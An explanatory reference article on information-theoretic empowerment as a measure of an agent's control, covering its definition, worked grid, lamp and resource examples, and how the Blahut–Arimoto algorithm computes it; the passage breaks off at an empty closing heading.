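# Information-theoretic empowerment as a measure of an agent's control

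## What does empowerment measure?

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings. An agent is anything that both acts and senses, such as an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world. Empowerment is measured in bits and is roughly the amount of information that the agent's choice of actions over the next few steps could leave in what it senses afterwards. Calculating it doesn't require specifying a goal. A group at the University of Hertfordshire proposed the measure in 2005. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by collecting rewards, have since used it as a reward that doesn't need to be tailored to a task. More recently, AI safety researchers have taken it up. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig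 (2026) treat it as one of two existing ways to quantify power. They are concerned with both AI systems that amass power and people who may gradually lose it.

### A score without a task

An adaptive machine needs some way to prefer one situation to another. Designers usually give it a utility function, a rule that assigns every situation a score. *Empowerment*, one of the two 2005 papers in which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea, starts from the problem that somebody has to write this function, adjust it until the machine behaves, and repeat the work for each new task. Living things seem to partly avoid this problem through homeostasis, the regulation of a few essential quantities such as body temperature and sugar level. The mechanism is much the same in all organisms, but the set of regulated quantities had to evolve separately for each kind.

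The three researchers wanted a single score that would apply to any organism. Their examples were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. They argued that each is worth having because it lets its owner do more next. Othello players already used a similar measure called "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, and all else being equal they do well to increase it. The proposal also had a biological motivation. Evolution corrects behaviour largely through death, which is too sparse a signal to teach an individual much, so a score that an organism could work out from its immediate circumstances might help it survive. This remains a conjecture, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later survey from the same university, say that the work up to then had not settled it. The definition of empowerment does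 not depend on whether the conjecture is true.

Counting an agent's actions doesn't fully measure its control, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the other paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagine an agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same to it. That agent has no control. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states, and can tell them apart, has two futures to choose from. To cover the cases in between, the three researchers use Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication.

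### The definition

Shannon's theory begins with entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair eight-sided die has 3, and a coin with two heads has 0. In general, the entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the values X can take.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable when somebody learns another. For an action A and a later sensor reading S,

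I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the reading that remains once the action is known. The quantity is symmetric, so it also has a reading in reverse: it is how much an observer who sees only the sensor would learn, on average, about which action the agent took.

A channel is a table that gives the probability of each outcome for each input. In telephony, the input is the message and the outcome is what arrives at the other end. In empowerment, the input is an action or a sequence of actions, and the outcome is a sensor reading. Mutual information depends on both this table and how often the sender uses each input. For example, someone who always sends the same message transmits no information, even over a perfect line. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies can achieve, so it depends only on the table.

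Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its own later sensing. For an agent in state s that takes n actions,

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s).

Here n is the horizon, Sₙ is the sensor reading after the last action, and p(a₁, …, aₙ) is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action sequence. Empowerment is 0 when the agent's actions have no effect on what it senses. When chance plays no part, each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart.

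The table must record what follows when somebody sets the action from outside, as in an experiment. Open umbrellas and wet streets often occur together, but opening an umbrella does not make it rain. If the table recorded only which events occur together, the umbrella's owner would appear to control the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore build the channel from interventions.

Empowerment also depends on the state s. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, gives the example of a world with three cells in a line, where the agent can step left, step right or stay. From the middle, the agent can reach all three cells, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. From either end it can reach only two, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent is equally likely to be at either end and does not know which, the capacity falls to 0.58 bits, because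 the same action can lead to different cells. Most work therefore calculates empowerment separately for each state.

### Why the influence has to come back

An agent's empowerment includes only the effects that reach its own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues argue for this with the example of a neurosurgeon, who may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, the patient will never know of this control, and it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. They also consider a page that someone can turn with either hand. The two actions are the same if we consider only which page lies open at the end, but they differ if we include everything the reader feels and sees on the way. No fact about the world determines which way of counting is right, and empowerment depends on which sensors are chosen.

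Defining empowerment in terms of an agent's sensor readings means that the agent could in principle estimate it from its own experience, without an outside view of the world. But an agent can then have large effects and no empowerment over them. If a factory poisons a river and has no instrument in the water, the poisoning adds nothing to its empowerment. Much later work, including most of the 2026 papers discussed here, avoids this problem by replacing the sensor reading with the state of the environment. The two versions are equivalent when the agent senses the whole state.

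### Counting cells on a grid

If each action sequence has exactly one outcome, empowerment depends only on the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Knowing the actions then determines the outcome, so H(S | A) = 0 and only H(S), the uncertainty about the outcome, is left to maximise. H(S) is largest when all N reachable outcomes are equally likely, which gives an empowerment of log₂ N.

The standard illustration is an endless square grid on which an agent senses its own position and can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. Klyubin and colleagues report that it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which is 5 cells in one step and 13 in two. If the agent is in a corner with walls on two sides, moving into either wall leaves it where it is, so three of its five actions have the same result. The corner figures below are this report's own calculation.

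| Starting cell | Steps | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Open ground | 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The agent in the corner still has the same five actions and the same 25 two-step sequences, but they end in fewer different places. Klyubin and colleagues found the same pattern in a walled maze of 10 by 10 cells. One-step empowerment there ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or go back, to the maximum of 2.32 bits.

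The logarithm makes differences look small. In two steps, an agent can reach 13 places from the open cell and 6 from the corner, but its empowerment in the two cells differs by little more than 1 bit.

### Adding noise

Consider an agent with two actions, left and right, and two outcomes. Without noise, its empowerment is 1 bit. If the outcomes are swapped one time in ten, so that left leads right and right leads left, the empowerment can be calculated in three lines. This calculation is the reference's own.

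Each action leads to one of two outcomes, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. H(S | A) is therefore 0.47 bits regardless of how often the agent takes each action. H(S) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent takes both actions equally often, so empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

An error rate of 10% removes almost half of the agent's control, because nobody can tell from the outcome which tenth of the cases went wrong, so every outcome is a little doubtful. Capdepuy gives a value of 0.19 bits for an error rate of 25%. At 50% empowerment is zero, and at 100% it returns to one bit. An agent whose actions always do the opposite of their label has complete control, since empowerment depends on whether different actions lead to reliably different outcomes, even if those outcomes don't match the labels. Adding useless actions does not increase empowerment.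 With a 10% error rate, a third action that leads left or right at random would leave it at 0.53 bits, because the best rule for choosing actions would never use it (own calculation).

In these small cases symmetry shows where the maximum lies. Less tidy channels need an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, to find it.

### What the agent could do and what it does

Empowerment measures an agent's potential because the maximum in its definition is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never adopt. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining that somebody has removed the agent's controller and is studying the "empty shell" that remains. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point about their own version, which uses the maximising behaviour to score a state rather than to predict what anyone will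 do there.

Capdepuy explicitly distinguished empowerment, the potential flow of information from actions to sensors, from the flow that an agent's real controller produces. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction using the existing terms potential empowerment and effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the quantity defined above. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's choices and its later states under a particular way of behaving, with no maximization over behaviour, and it can never exceed potential empowerment.

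Some numbers from the examples above show how far the two can part (own calculation). On open ground, with one step to take:

- an agent that always goes north has a potential empowerment of 2.32 bits and an effective empowerment of 0;
- an agent that goes north or south on the toss of a coin has the same potential and an effective empowerment of 1 bit.

An agent that picks at random among its 25 two-step sequences has an effective empowerment of 3.54 bits. This is slightly below the maximum of 3.70 because five of the sequences lead back to the starting cell, while only one leads to the cell two places north. In the noisy world of left and right, an agent that chooses left nine times in ten has an effective empowerment of about 0.21 bits out of a possible 0.53.

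Empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the set of actions, but not on the policy (the rule by which the agent acts), according to a technical note in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Effective empowerment also depends on the policy. Researchers sometimes prefer effective empowerment simply because it avoids the maximisation. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses it as a tractable substitute when the agent is a person writing text.

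Potential empowerment also assumes that the agent is free to carry out any sequence of actions, whether or not it knows which sequence leads where. A beginner and a concert pianist at the same keyboard can press much the same keys, so they would score much the same. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true behaviour of the environment, subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about it, and "true" empowerment would be what the agent can actually do. Ideally one would measure the last of these, but the standard formula does not provide it.

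### Plans made in advance and plans that react

The formula above describes open-loop control, in which the agent chooses all n actions before it begins. In closed-loop control, each action may depend on what the agent has observed so far. Klyubin and colleagues explicitly chose the open-loop form, in which the agent acts "blindly", and noted that feedback makes the computation more intricate. The choice makes no difference when the environment is deterministic and only the final state counts, because the agent could have predicted all its observations.

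When outcomes depend on chance, seeing a random event before acting can give an agent full control over something it otherwise couldn't control at all. Suppose a fair coin lands in view after the first step, and the agent then presses one of two buttons that control a lamp. The first button lights the lamp on heads and leaves it dark on tails, and the second does the reverse. An agent that must pick its button before the coin lands has 0 bits of control over the lamp, because the lamp is lit half the time whichever button it picks. An agent that sees the coin first can choose whether the lamp is lit, so it has 1 bit of control (own calculation).

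*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) gives a fuller example, a noisy grid world in which an agent that walks blindly from the centre is more likely to be reset the longer its plan is. Open-loop empowerment therefore falls at the centre as plans get longer, and it is highest inside a corridor in one corner. Closed-loop empowerment at the centre rises with plan length. An agent that followed open-loop empowerment would wrongly head for the corridor. Salge and colleagues had guessed three years earlier that feedback would change little in most scenarios. This grid world seems designed as a counterexample, so it doesn't show how common such cases are, but noise that an agent can correct as it goes is not unusual.

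Feedback complicates the measurement because an agent that reacts to the world, such as one that takes an umbrella when it sees rain coming, will have actions that correlate with later states even where it influences nothing. Plain mutual information would count this correlation as control. Directed information, which Massey introduced in 1990 and Capdepuy brought into the theory of empowerment, avoids this problem. At each step, it adds only the information that the actions so far provide about the newest state beyond what the earlier states already provided, so rain that the agent saw coming adds nothing. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats this version as the right starting point because it is more general. Ji and colleagues handle closed-loop control differently. Their agent chooses once, at the start, among reactive policies called skills, and empowerment is the maximum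 information that a later state could carry about this choice.

These versions give different values even for the same cell of the same grid, so an empowerment value is hard to interpret without knowing which definition produced it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information and count the whole path, whereas the original definition counts only the end point. Their value is never lower than the original one, and in a deterministic world it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. Two steps on open ground allow 25 paths, which gives 4.64 bits instead of 3.70 (own calculation).

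### Having empowerment and seeking it

The formula assigns an empowerment value to a state, much as a map assigns a height to a place. An agent can be in a state with high empowerment without wanting empowerment or doing anything to get it.

A designer can make an agent seek empowerment by using the value as a reward. Klyubin and colleagues saw two ways for an agent to raise this value. It can go to parts of the world where its actions have clearer effects, or it can change its own sensors and actuators. Capdepuy expects an agent that does the first in a maze to walk towards the cells that are close to many others, stop there, and return if something pushes it away.

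The formula itself does not maximise over that behaviour, and the phrase "empowerment maximisation" can hide the difference. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses the phrase for training that both brings the agent's behaviour closer to the capacity of its current state and steers the agent to states where the capacity is high. Ji and colleagues separate the two with an agent on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the top, where every way down is open, and stays there. Policies that maximise effective empowerment leave the top in different directions, and so lose the options that made it valuable. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, train one policy of each kind. One learns distinguishable skills, which are used to estimate how much control a given state gives the agent. The other receives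 that estimate as its reward and learns to travel to states where it is high.

On the grid, an agent's empowerment does not depend on whether it seeks empowerment. An agent programmed to stand still on open ground has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment, while an agent in the corner has 1.58 bits even if it is programmed to move towards open ground, where its empowerment would be higher.

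## Can one number stand in for money, tools and access?

A corner is a bad place for an agent because the walls put some cells out of reach. The researchers who proposed empowerment thought that being poor, unimportant or ill is bad for much the same reason. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes the measure as an attempt to unify drives that look unrelated, such as accumulating money, becoming the leader of a gang and staying healthy. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues had already drawn from the same idea the rule of thumb that people who don't know what to do should choose actions that lead to more status, power, money and control.

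In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues make the same point with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They decide this without imagining their lives with and without it. According to the survey, a corkscrew, like wealth or health, leaves its owner better prepared for whatever comes, and empowerment quantifies this preparedness.

Bits of empowerment can replace a list of resources only if resources raise empowerment and the number of bits each resource adds measures what we want to know about it. We can expect money and rank to raise empowerment because they let their owners do more. But neither that expectation nor the experiments settle whether bits summarise them well.

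### Mazes, boxes and poles

In the walled maze of 10 by 10 cells, an agent with ten steps can reach about 85 cells from the best starting cell and about 23 from the worst (own calculation from the reported 6.41 and 4.50 bits). Klyubin and colleagues compared these values with the average walking distance from each cell to all the others. Cells with short average distances tended to have high empowerment. Such cells are good places to wait for an agent that might be sent anywhere, so empowerment roughly agreed with a sensible special-purpose measure, even though empowerment isn't defined in terms of distance. They expected the two measures to diverge if a predator entered the maze. Walking distances would stay the same, but a dead agent would have zero empowerment because all its actions have the same effect.

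The maze tests access. To test the value of an object, the same researchers put a single box on the endless grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. An immovable box lowers this to 5.86 bits at worst, the equivalent of losing three cells. If the agent can push the box, it can end in the same cell with the box in different places. This raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations instead of 61 (own calculation). The pushable box adds nothing if the agent can't sense it or if it is more than five cells away.

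Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, found a similar effect with a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. A waiting passenger raises three-step empowerment in the cells nearby, because the taxi can now pick somebody up. Once the passenger is aboard, empowerment rises around the destination in the same way, because the taxi can drop the passenger off there. The calculation uses no information about the taxi's purpose. The gain is larger at the destination, partly because the simulation puts the taxi back in the centre after each delivery. That jump counts as an extra outcome, although it is irrelevant to the passenger.

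Jung and colleagues' main experiments used standard control problems, such as balancing a pole, in which positions and speeds vary smoothly and the agent has to learn how its actions work. They report that the states with the highest empowerment were also the ones a designer would naturally choose as the goal. An agent that always moved towards higher empowerment could balance the pole from a wide range of starting positions. They acknowledge that these problems are of a particular kind, in which the aim is to keep a system going and failure leaves the agent with no control. Because staying in control is nearly the whole task in such problems, the results are much weaker evidence about tasks in which an agent has to use something up to get what it wants.

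### A block can be a tool or an obstacle

In the 2014 experiments, Salge and colleagues let an agent rebuild its surroundings in a world made of blocks, as in the computer game Minecraft. In each turn the agent can move, take a block or put one down, and it can carry only one. For each possible action, it simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 further steps from the resulting state and counts the different places where it ends up. It then takes the action with the highest count. The count covers only the agent's location, not where the blocks are or whether the agent is carrying one.

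In the first experiment, the researchers ran the same program in three different bodies for 1,000 turns each. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases from what it dug up. A flying agent cleared blocks away and destroyed them. An agent that could do neither usually stayed where it was, since it could not have climbed out of any hole it dug. The researchers also calculated how much empowerment each body would have in the worlds the others had made. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment in their own world than in the other's. A block's value in bits therefore depends on which agent has it, because the climber can build with blocks that would only get in the flyer's way.

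In a second world, a line of lava cut the agent off from most of the ground. The agent usually picked up a block at a safe distance, put it over the lava and walked across. Picking up the block and later putting it down each increased the number of places the agent could reach within 15 steps, so it built a bridge without planning to. The count ignored what the agent was carrying, so the block mattered only because it helped the agent reach more places. The pushable box was different, because its own position was part of the outcome. Money is usually more like the block, because it matters for what it lets its owner do.

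In a third world, lava slowly flooded the ground. Agents built islands, dug caves or dammed the flow, and none died in about 50 trials. Nobody had added a penalty for dying, but the program avoided death because a dead agent can't go anywhere. These results are striking for such a simple rule, but the agent had a perfect model of its world, and it had room for only one block, so it couldn't accumulate anything.

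There is less evidence about people. Salge and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith of people doing a manual control task. Participants associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. This is consistent with a drive for control, but it does not show that money or status works the same way.

### Fetching a key

In the most direct test of a tool, Ji and colleagues (2026) put an agent at the bottom of a hallway in a 5-by-5 grid. At the top was a key that the agent needed to enter some areas of the grid. The agent's reward was the empowerment of its current state. It learned to walk to the top, pick up the key, and return to the centre cell, where it stayed. It had already passed through that cell on the way to the key, but the cell had higher empowerment once the agent held the key. A login credential would be the same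 kind of resource.

The test is easy because the key is the only useful object and takes a few steps to fetch. The agent never has to choose between two resources or give one up. Its horizon is also long for such a small world, about 100 steps on average, so an agent that hasn't fetched the key yet can still reach almost everywhere that an agent holding it can. Empowerment measures what an agent can reach within its horizon, so owning something matters only to the extent that it saves steps.

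### What a stock of coins is worth

None of these experiments involves a stock of resources, although accumulating money was one of the original examples. Suppose an agent faces ten lamps, all off, and has ten steps. In each step it can spend a coin to light one lamp, which then stays lit, or do nothing. The outcome is the pattern of lamps at the end. With one coin, the agent can produce 11 patterns, because it can light any one of the ten lamps or none. With more coins, it can produce every pattern that has at most that many lamps lit (own calculation).

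| Coins | End states | Empowerment | Added by the last coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 2 | 56 | 5.81 bits | 2.35 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 9.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 20 | 1,024 | 10 bits | 0 bits |

Each coin adds less empowerment than the one before. The tenth adds almost nothing because it makes only one new pattern possible, the one with every lamp lit. An agent with a million coins would still have only 10 bits. Time can lower this limit. With only three steps, an agent with ten coins has 7.46 bits, the same as an agent with three.

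Reserves therefore add nothing to the measure here, and neither do spare copies of a tool, because nothing in this world ever breaks. Suppose instead that an agent controls a lamp with a switch that fails one time in ten. The agent then has 0.76 bits of control over the lamp. With a second switch that fails independently, and time to try both, it has 0.96 bits (own calculation). A spare or other safeguard raises the measure only if the channel includes the failure it protects against.

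Counting the purse as part of the outcome would give reserves some value, but for a strange reason. If an agent with 20 coins can also throw coins away, one per step, it has 6,144 end states, or 12.58 bits (own calculation). The extra 2.58 bits arise because the agent can reach the same pattern of lamps with different amounts of money left, by wasting different amounts.

A common scale also implies exchange rates. For the agent with one coin, a second coin is worth as much as 45 extra lamps to choose from, because either would raise it to 56 end states. For the agent with ten coins, another coin adds nothing, while one extra lamp adds almost a full bit. These rates depend on what else is in the world, but not on what any of it is for or whether the added options serve anybody's goals. If the agent also had a dose of antidote that it could give to a patient or withhold, and a spare step in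 which to do so, it would gain exactly 1 bit. The second coin added more than twice as much, even if the lamps are decorative.

### When bits add up

Leading a group was another of the original examples. According to Salge and colleagues, earlier simulations had found that agents who coordinate can raise their overall empowerment, while unpredictable ones act as noise and lower the empowerment of an agent dealing with them. Suppose a leader orders ten followers to go left or right, and each independently does the opposite one time in ten. Each follower is then a copy of the noisy left-and-right world described earlier, which had an empowerment of 0.53 bits. If the leader can give each follower a separate order, the leader's empowerment is ten times that, or 5.3 bits (own calculation).

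Empowerment adds in this way when channels are independent, meaning that each has its own inputs and outcomes and using one doesn't interfere with another. In a world without chance, the numbers of outcomes multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Two separate boards, each with ten lamps and five coins, have 638 × 638 end states between them, which gives 18.63 bits, twice the value of one board. Reaching all of these states requires ten steps, enough to spend all the coins. If the agent has only five steps for both boards, it can light at most five of the twenty lamps, and empowerment falls to 14.41 bits (own calculation). Resources that draw on the same time, hands or attention are worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

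A bottleneck can make a resource add almost nothing to empowerment. If the leader can only shout one order to everybody, there are just two inputs, and ten followers give slightly less than 1 bit (own calculation). The extra people make it clearer which order was given but add no new outcomes, so an eleventh follower would barely change the figure. Giving the leader ten telephones raises empowerment to 5.3 bits with the same ten followers. A low value therefore doesn't show that an agent has few resources, since the agent may lack only one cheap part needed to use them.

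Some resources have value only in combination. If the ten lamps are behind a locked door and again only the lamps are counted, the coin and the key are each worth 0 bits alone but 3.46 bits together (own calculation). Whichever the agent obtains second seems to bring all the value. Empowerment gives a total for the agent in its situation, and its definition does not divide that total among the things the agent has. This limits its use as a replacement for a list, which can be checked item by item.

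### Paying for control in joules

Energy is a resource that almost every other resource depends on. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose treating it as the price of control. Their empowerment per joule is the highest ratio of mutual information to expected energy cost that any way of choosing actions can achieve. They recommend reporting a curve as well, which gives the most control available for each energy budget:

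E(B) = max of I(A; S), over all p(a) with an expected cost of at most B.

Here A is the whole sequence of actions and B is the budget in joules.

In the world of lamps, suppose that lighting a lamp uses one joule and the agent's average energy use is limited. A limit of 1 joule gives 4.69 bits of empowerment, 2 joules give 7.22 and 5 joules give the full 10 (own calculation). One joule gives more than one coin because the limit applies to the average, so the agent can sometimes light several lamps if it often lights none. Five joules are enough for full control because an agent that is equally likely to produce each of the 1,024 patterns lights five lamps on average. The slope of the curve of empowerment against energy shows how many bits each extra joule adds, and it falls as the limit rises.

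The ratio is harder to interpret. It is 2 bits per joule at a budget of 5 joules, 4.7 at 1 joule and 11.4 at 0.01 joules, and it rises without limit as the budget shrinks (own calculation). Doing nothing uses no energy in this example, so an agent that almost never acts gets the best score. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that the ratio is sensitive when resource use is near zero, and ask for idle consumption to be reported separately. If the agent uses 1 joule just by being switched on, the ratio peaks at about 2.4 bits per joule (own calculation).

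The ratio also depends on which energy uses are counted. A robot's motors may use little energy while its computers and cooling use a lot, and Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting everything needed to produce the control. Energy left in a battery or a spring is recorded separately, so a full battery doesn't count as control in its own right. As a reference point, they use the minimum heat that physics requires for erasing one bit of memory, which corresponds to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. They think a limit of this order is plausible for control too, and that real machines are far below it. They do not calculate empowerment per joule for any machine, and their one worked example concerns learning. Their proposal keeps bits and joules as separate quantities, so it uses two numbers instead of one.

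### Resources that pay off later

An agent's reserves often matter most after the period being examined. As Klyubin and colleagues pointed out in 2008, empowerment detects only what the agent's actions can reach within the horizon. On a uniform grid, it grows slowly as the horizon gets longer and jumps when the horizon first reaches an object the agent can manipulate, which contributes nothing until then. Suppose the agent with two coins can deposit one and get five back after the last step. The deposit is profitable, but it lowers the agent's empowerment from 5.81 bits to 3.46 (own calculation).

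A longer horizon would include the repayment, but it can also erase differences that matter. In the maze of 100 cells, an agent with enough time can reach every cell from anywhere, so every starting cell has an empowerment of 6.64 bits, whether it is a dead end or a crossroads (own calculation). Comparing resources therefore requires a period long enough for them to be useful and short enough that having them still makes a difference. The right period probably varies by resource, and would be different for a corkscrew and a pension.

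Empowerment also ignores whether the agent could come back from an outcome. In the block world, the agent that could neither climb nor fly got credit for every place it could dig down to, although it would never have got out again. Salge and colleagues mention a variant by Kim and Polani, called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return to where it started. This would remove the credit for digging down, but it would also make every coin in the lamp example worthless, because nobody can put a lamp out again or get the coin back.

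## How is empowerment computed exactly, and what does it cost?

In an environment without randomness, computing empowerment means counting the outcomes the agent can reach. Noise makes it necessary to also find how often the agent should use each action. In 1972, Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published the same method for doing this, now called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It takes a few lines of code and can get as close to the true value as needed. Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation because the table the algorithm starts from grows exponentially with the horizon.

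### The algorithm

The computation takes as input a known channel, given as a table with one row for each action a. That row is the outcome distribution P_a. A whole sequence of actions counts as one action here.

The algorithm gives each action a score for how far its outcomes stand out from the average. The score is a KL divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

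D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) log₂ [P(s) / Q(s)].

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if P allows an outcome that Q rules out. Salge and colleagues describe the procedure in steps that amount to these:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Average the outcome distributions, weighting each by the probability of its action. The result, q, is what an observer would expect to see without knowing the action.
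3. Calculate each action's score, D(P_a ‖ q).
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, unless a stopping rule says that the result is good enough.

The output is a distribution over actions, together with their average score. That average is the mutual information between action and outcome, so it is the estimate of empowerment.

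Step 4 shifts probability towards actions whose outcomes are more informative to an observer. As such an action becomes more common, the average q moves towards that action's outcomes and the action's score falls. At the optimum, every action in use has a score equal to the capacity, and no unused action has a higher score (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024, *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*). The starting distribution can be uneven, but every action needs a nonzero probability, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied.

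### An example by hand

Suppose a lamp is dark and an agent can either leave it alone (action 0) or press an unreliable switch (action 1). Action 0 always leaves the lamp dark (outcome 0), while action 1 lights it (outcome 1) half the time. The figures for this example are the reference's own calculation.

If the agent uses both actions equally often, the lamp ends up lit a quarter of the time. The scores are

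- leave it alone: log₂(1 / 0.75) = 0.415 bits;
- press the switch: ½ log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.208 bits.

The two scores average 0.311 bits. Leaving the lamp alone scores higher because its outcome is certain. Step 4 therefore multiplies the probability of leaving the lamp alone by 1.333 and the probability of pressing the switch by 1.155. After rescaling, the agent presses the switch 46.4% of the time.

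| Rounds completed | Share of action 1 | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.311 bits | 0.415 bits |
| 1 | 46.4% | 0.317 bits | 0.381 bits |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.320 bits | 0.359 bits |
| 5 | 41.0% | 0.322 bits | 0.331 bits |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.322 bits | 0.323 bits |

This channel is small enough to solve directly. The two scores are equal when the lamp is four times as likely to be dark as lit, so it must be lit one time in five. This happens when the agent presses the switch 40% of the time. Both scores are then log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.322 bits, which is the capacity.

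### Bounds from both sides

The average score in the table rises towards the capacity and the highest score falls towards it. Capacity is the most that any way of choosing actions can achieve, so the mutual information for any particular choice is a lower bound. The highest score is an upper bound because of a second formula for the same quantity, known as the dual:

C = min over q of max over a of D(P_a ‖ q).

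Here q can be any distribution over outcomes, whether or not some way of acting would produce it. To see why every q gives an upper bound, take any distribution p(a) over actions and call its average outcome distribution q_p. Then

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) D(P_a ‖ q) − D(q_p ‖ q).

The last term is never negative, so the mutual information is at most the average score against q, which is at most the highest score. This holds for every p(a), including the one that maximizes the mutual information, so the highest score against q is at least the capacity.

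A poor choice of q gives a bound that is true but useless. For the lamp, the upper bound is 1 bit if we guess that lit and dark are equally likely, but infinite if we guess that the lamp never lights.

A lower bound on empowerment remains valid even if the calculation leaves out most of the actions, but an upper bound has to cover all of them, since a single omitted action might have the highest score. Showing that an agent's empowerment is below a cap requires an upper bound.

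### Knowing when to stop

Salge and colleagues suggest running the algorithm for a fixed number of rounds or until the estimate changes by less than a chosen threshold. Neither rule guarantees that the estimate is close to the capacity. Suppose a million action sequences each leave a lamp lit or dark with equal probability, and one further sequence lights it nine times in ten. The capacity is 0.148 bits. The algorithm starts with an even distribution, which gives the useful sequence a probability of about one in a million, so the first estimate is about half a millionth of a bit. The next estimate is less than a millionth higher, so a threshold of one millionth would stop the algorithm with an estimate of almost zero. The upper bound on the capacity is still 0.531 bits, far above the estimate, which shows that the estimate is not yet reliable (own calculation).

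A safer rule is to stop when the two bounds are close. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did this for 50,000 random channels with eight actions and five outcomes, and brought the bounds to within 10⁻⁸ nats of each other (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A separate solver agreed with their results to about 10⁻¹⁰ bits on the 150 channels they checked, so numerical error is negligible for channels of this size.

*Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (Pinto and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a rule that needs only the probabilities from two successive rounds. If no input's probability has grown by more than a factor of 2 to the power of *a*, the estimate is within *a* bits of the capacity, so adding *a* to the estimate gives an upper bound.

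### How many rounds it takes

Arimoto showed that the algorithm needs at most about log(m)/ε rounds to come within ε of the capacity, where m is the number of actions. Each round takes work proportional to m × n, where n is the number of outcomes. For the lamp and an accuracy of 0.001 bits, the limit is 1,000 rounds, but ten are enough to bring both bounds that close. For all ten-step sequences of five actions, the limit is about 23,000 rounds, and for twenty steps about 46,000 (own calculation). The limit therefore grows only in proportion to the horizon.

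Fasoulakis and colleagues claim a much better bound, on the order of log(log(m)/ε) rounds for any fixed accuracy ε, but they treat a quantity that depends on m as a constant. They prove only that the distance to the optimum shrinks by a fraction of at least ε/log(m) per round. With this fraction written out, the guarantee is no better than Arimoto's (own calculation). The dependence on m matters for empowerment because m grows with every step of the horizon.

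The actual speed of convergence depends on the channel. For the lamp, each round eventually reduces the error in the action probabilities to about five eighths of its previous value (own calculation). Wang (2026), in *Relaxation Kernel, Spectral Dissipation, and Global Convergence of Blahut–Arimoto Dynamics*, derives a formula for this kind of factor in the version of the algorithm used for data compression. The formula depends on the solution, so it is more useful for explaining a run's speed afterwards than for predicting it. The slow cases are those in which an action that the optimum never uses has a score exactly equal to the capacity. The error in the action probabilities may then shrink only in proportion to one over the number of rounds, according to earlier work that Fasoulakis and colleagues summarise.

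*Efficient Approximation of Channel Capacities* (Sutter et al., 2014) uses the dual to derive explicit upper and lower bounds on capacity, and its method also handles constraints on how the sender may use the inputs. The guaranteed upper limit on its computation grows with the square of the number of outcomes, but it grows more slowly with the number of inputs than Arimoto's does. As with Arimoto's method, a single round takes work proportional to the size of the table, so changing methods does not avoid this basic computation.

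### Why the table gets so large

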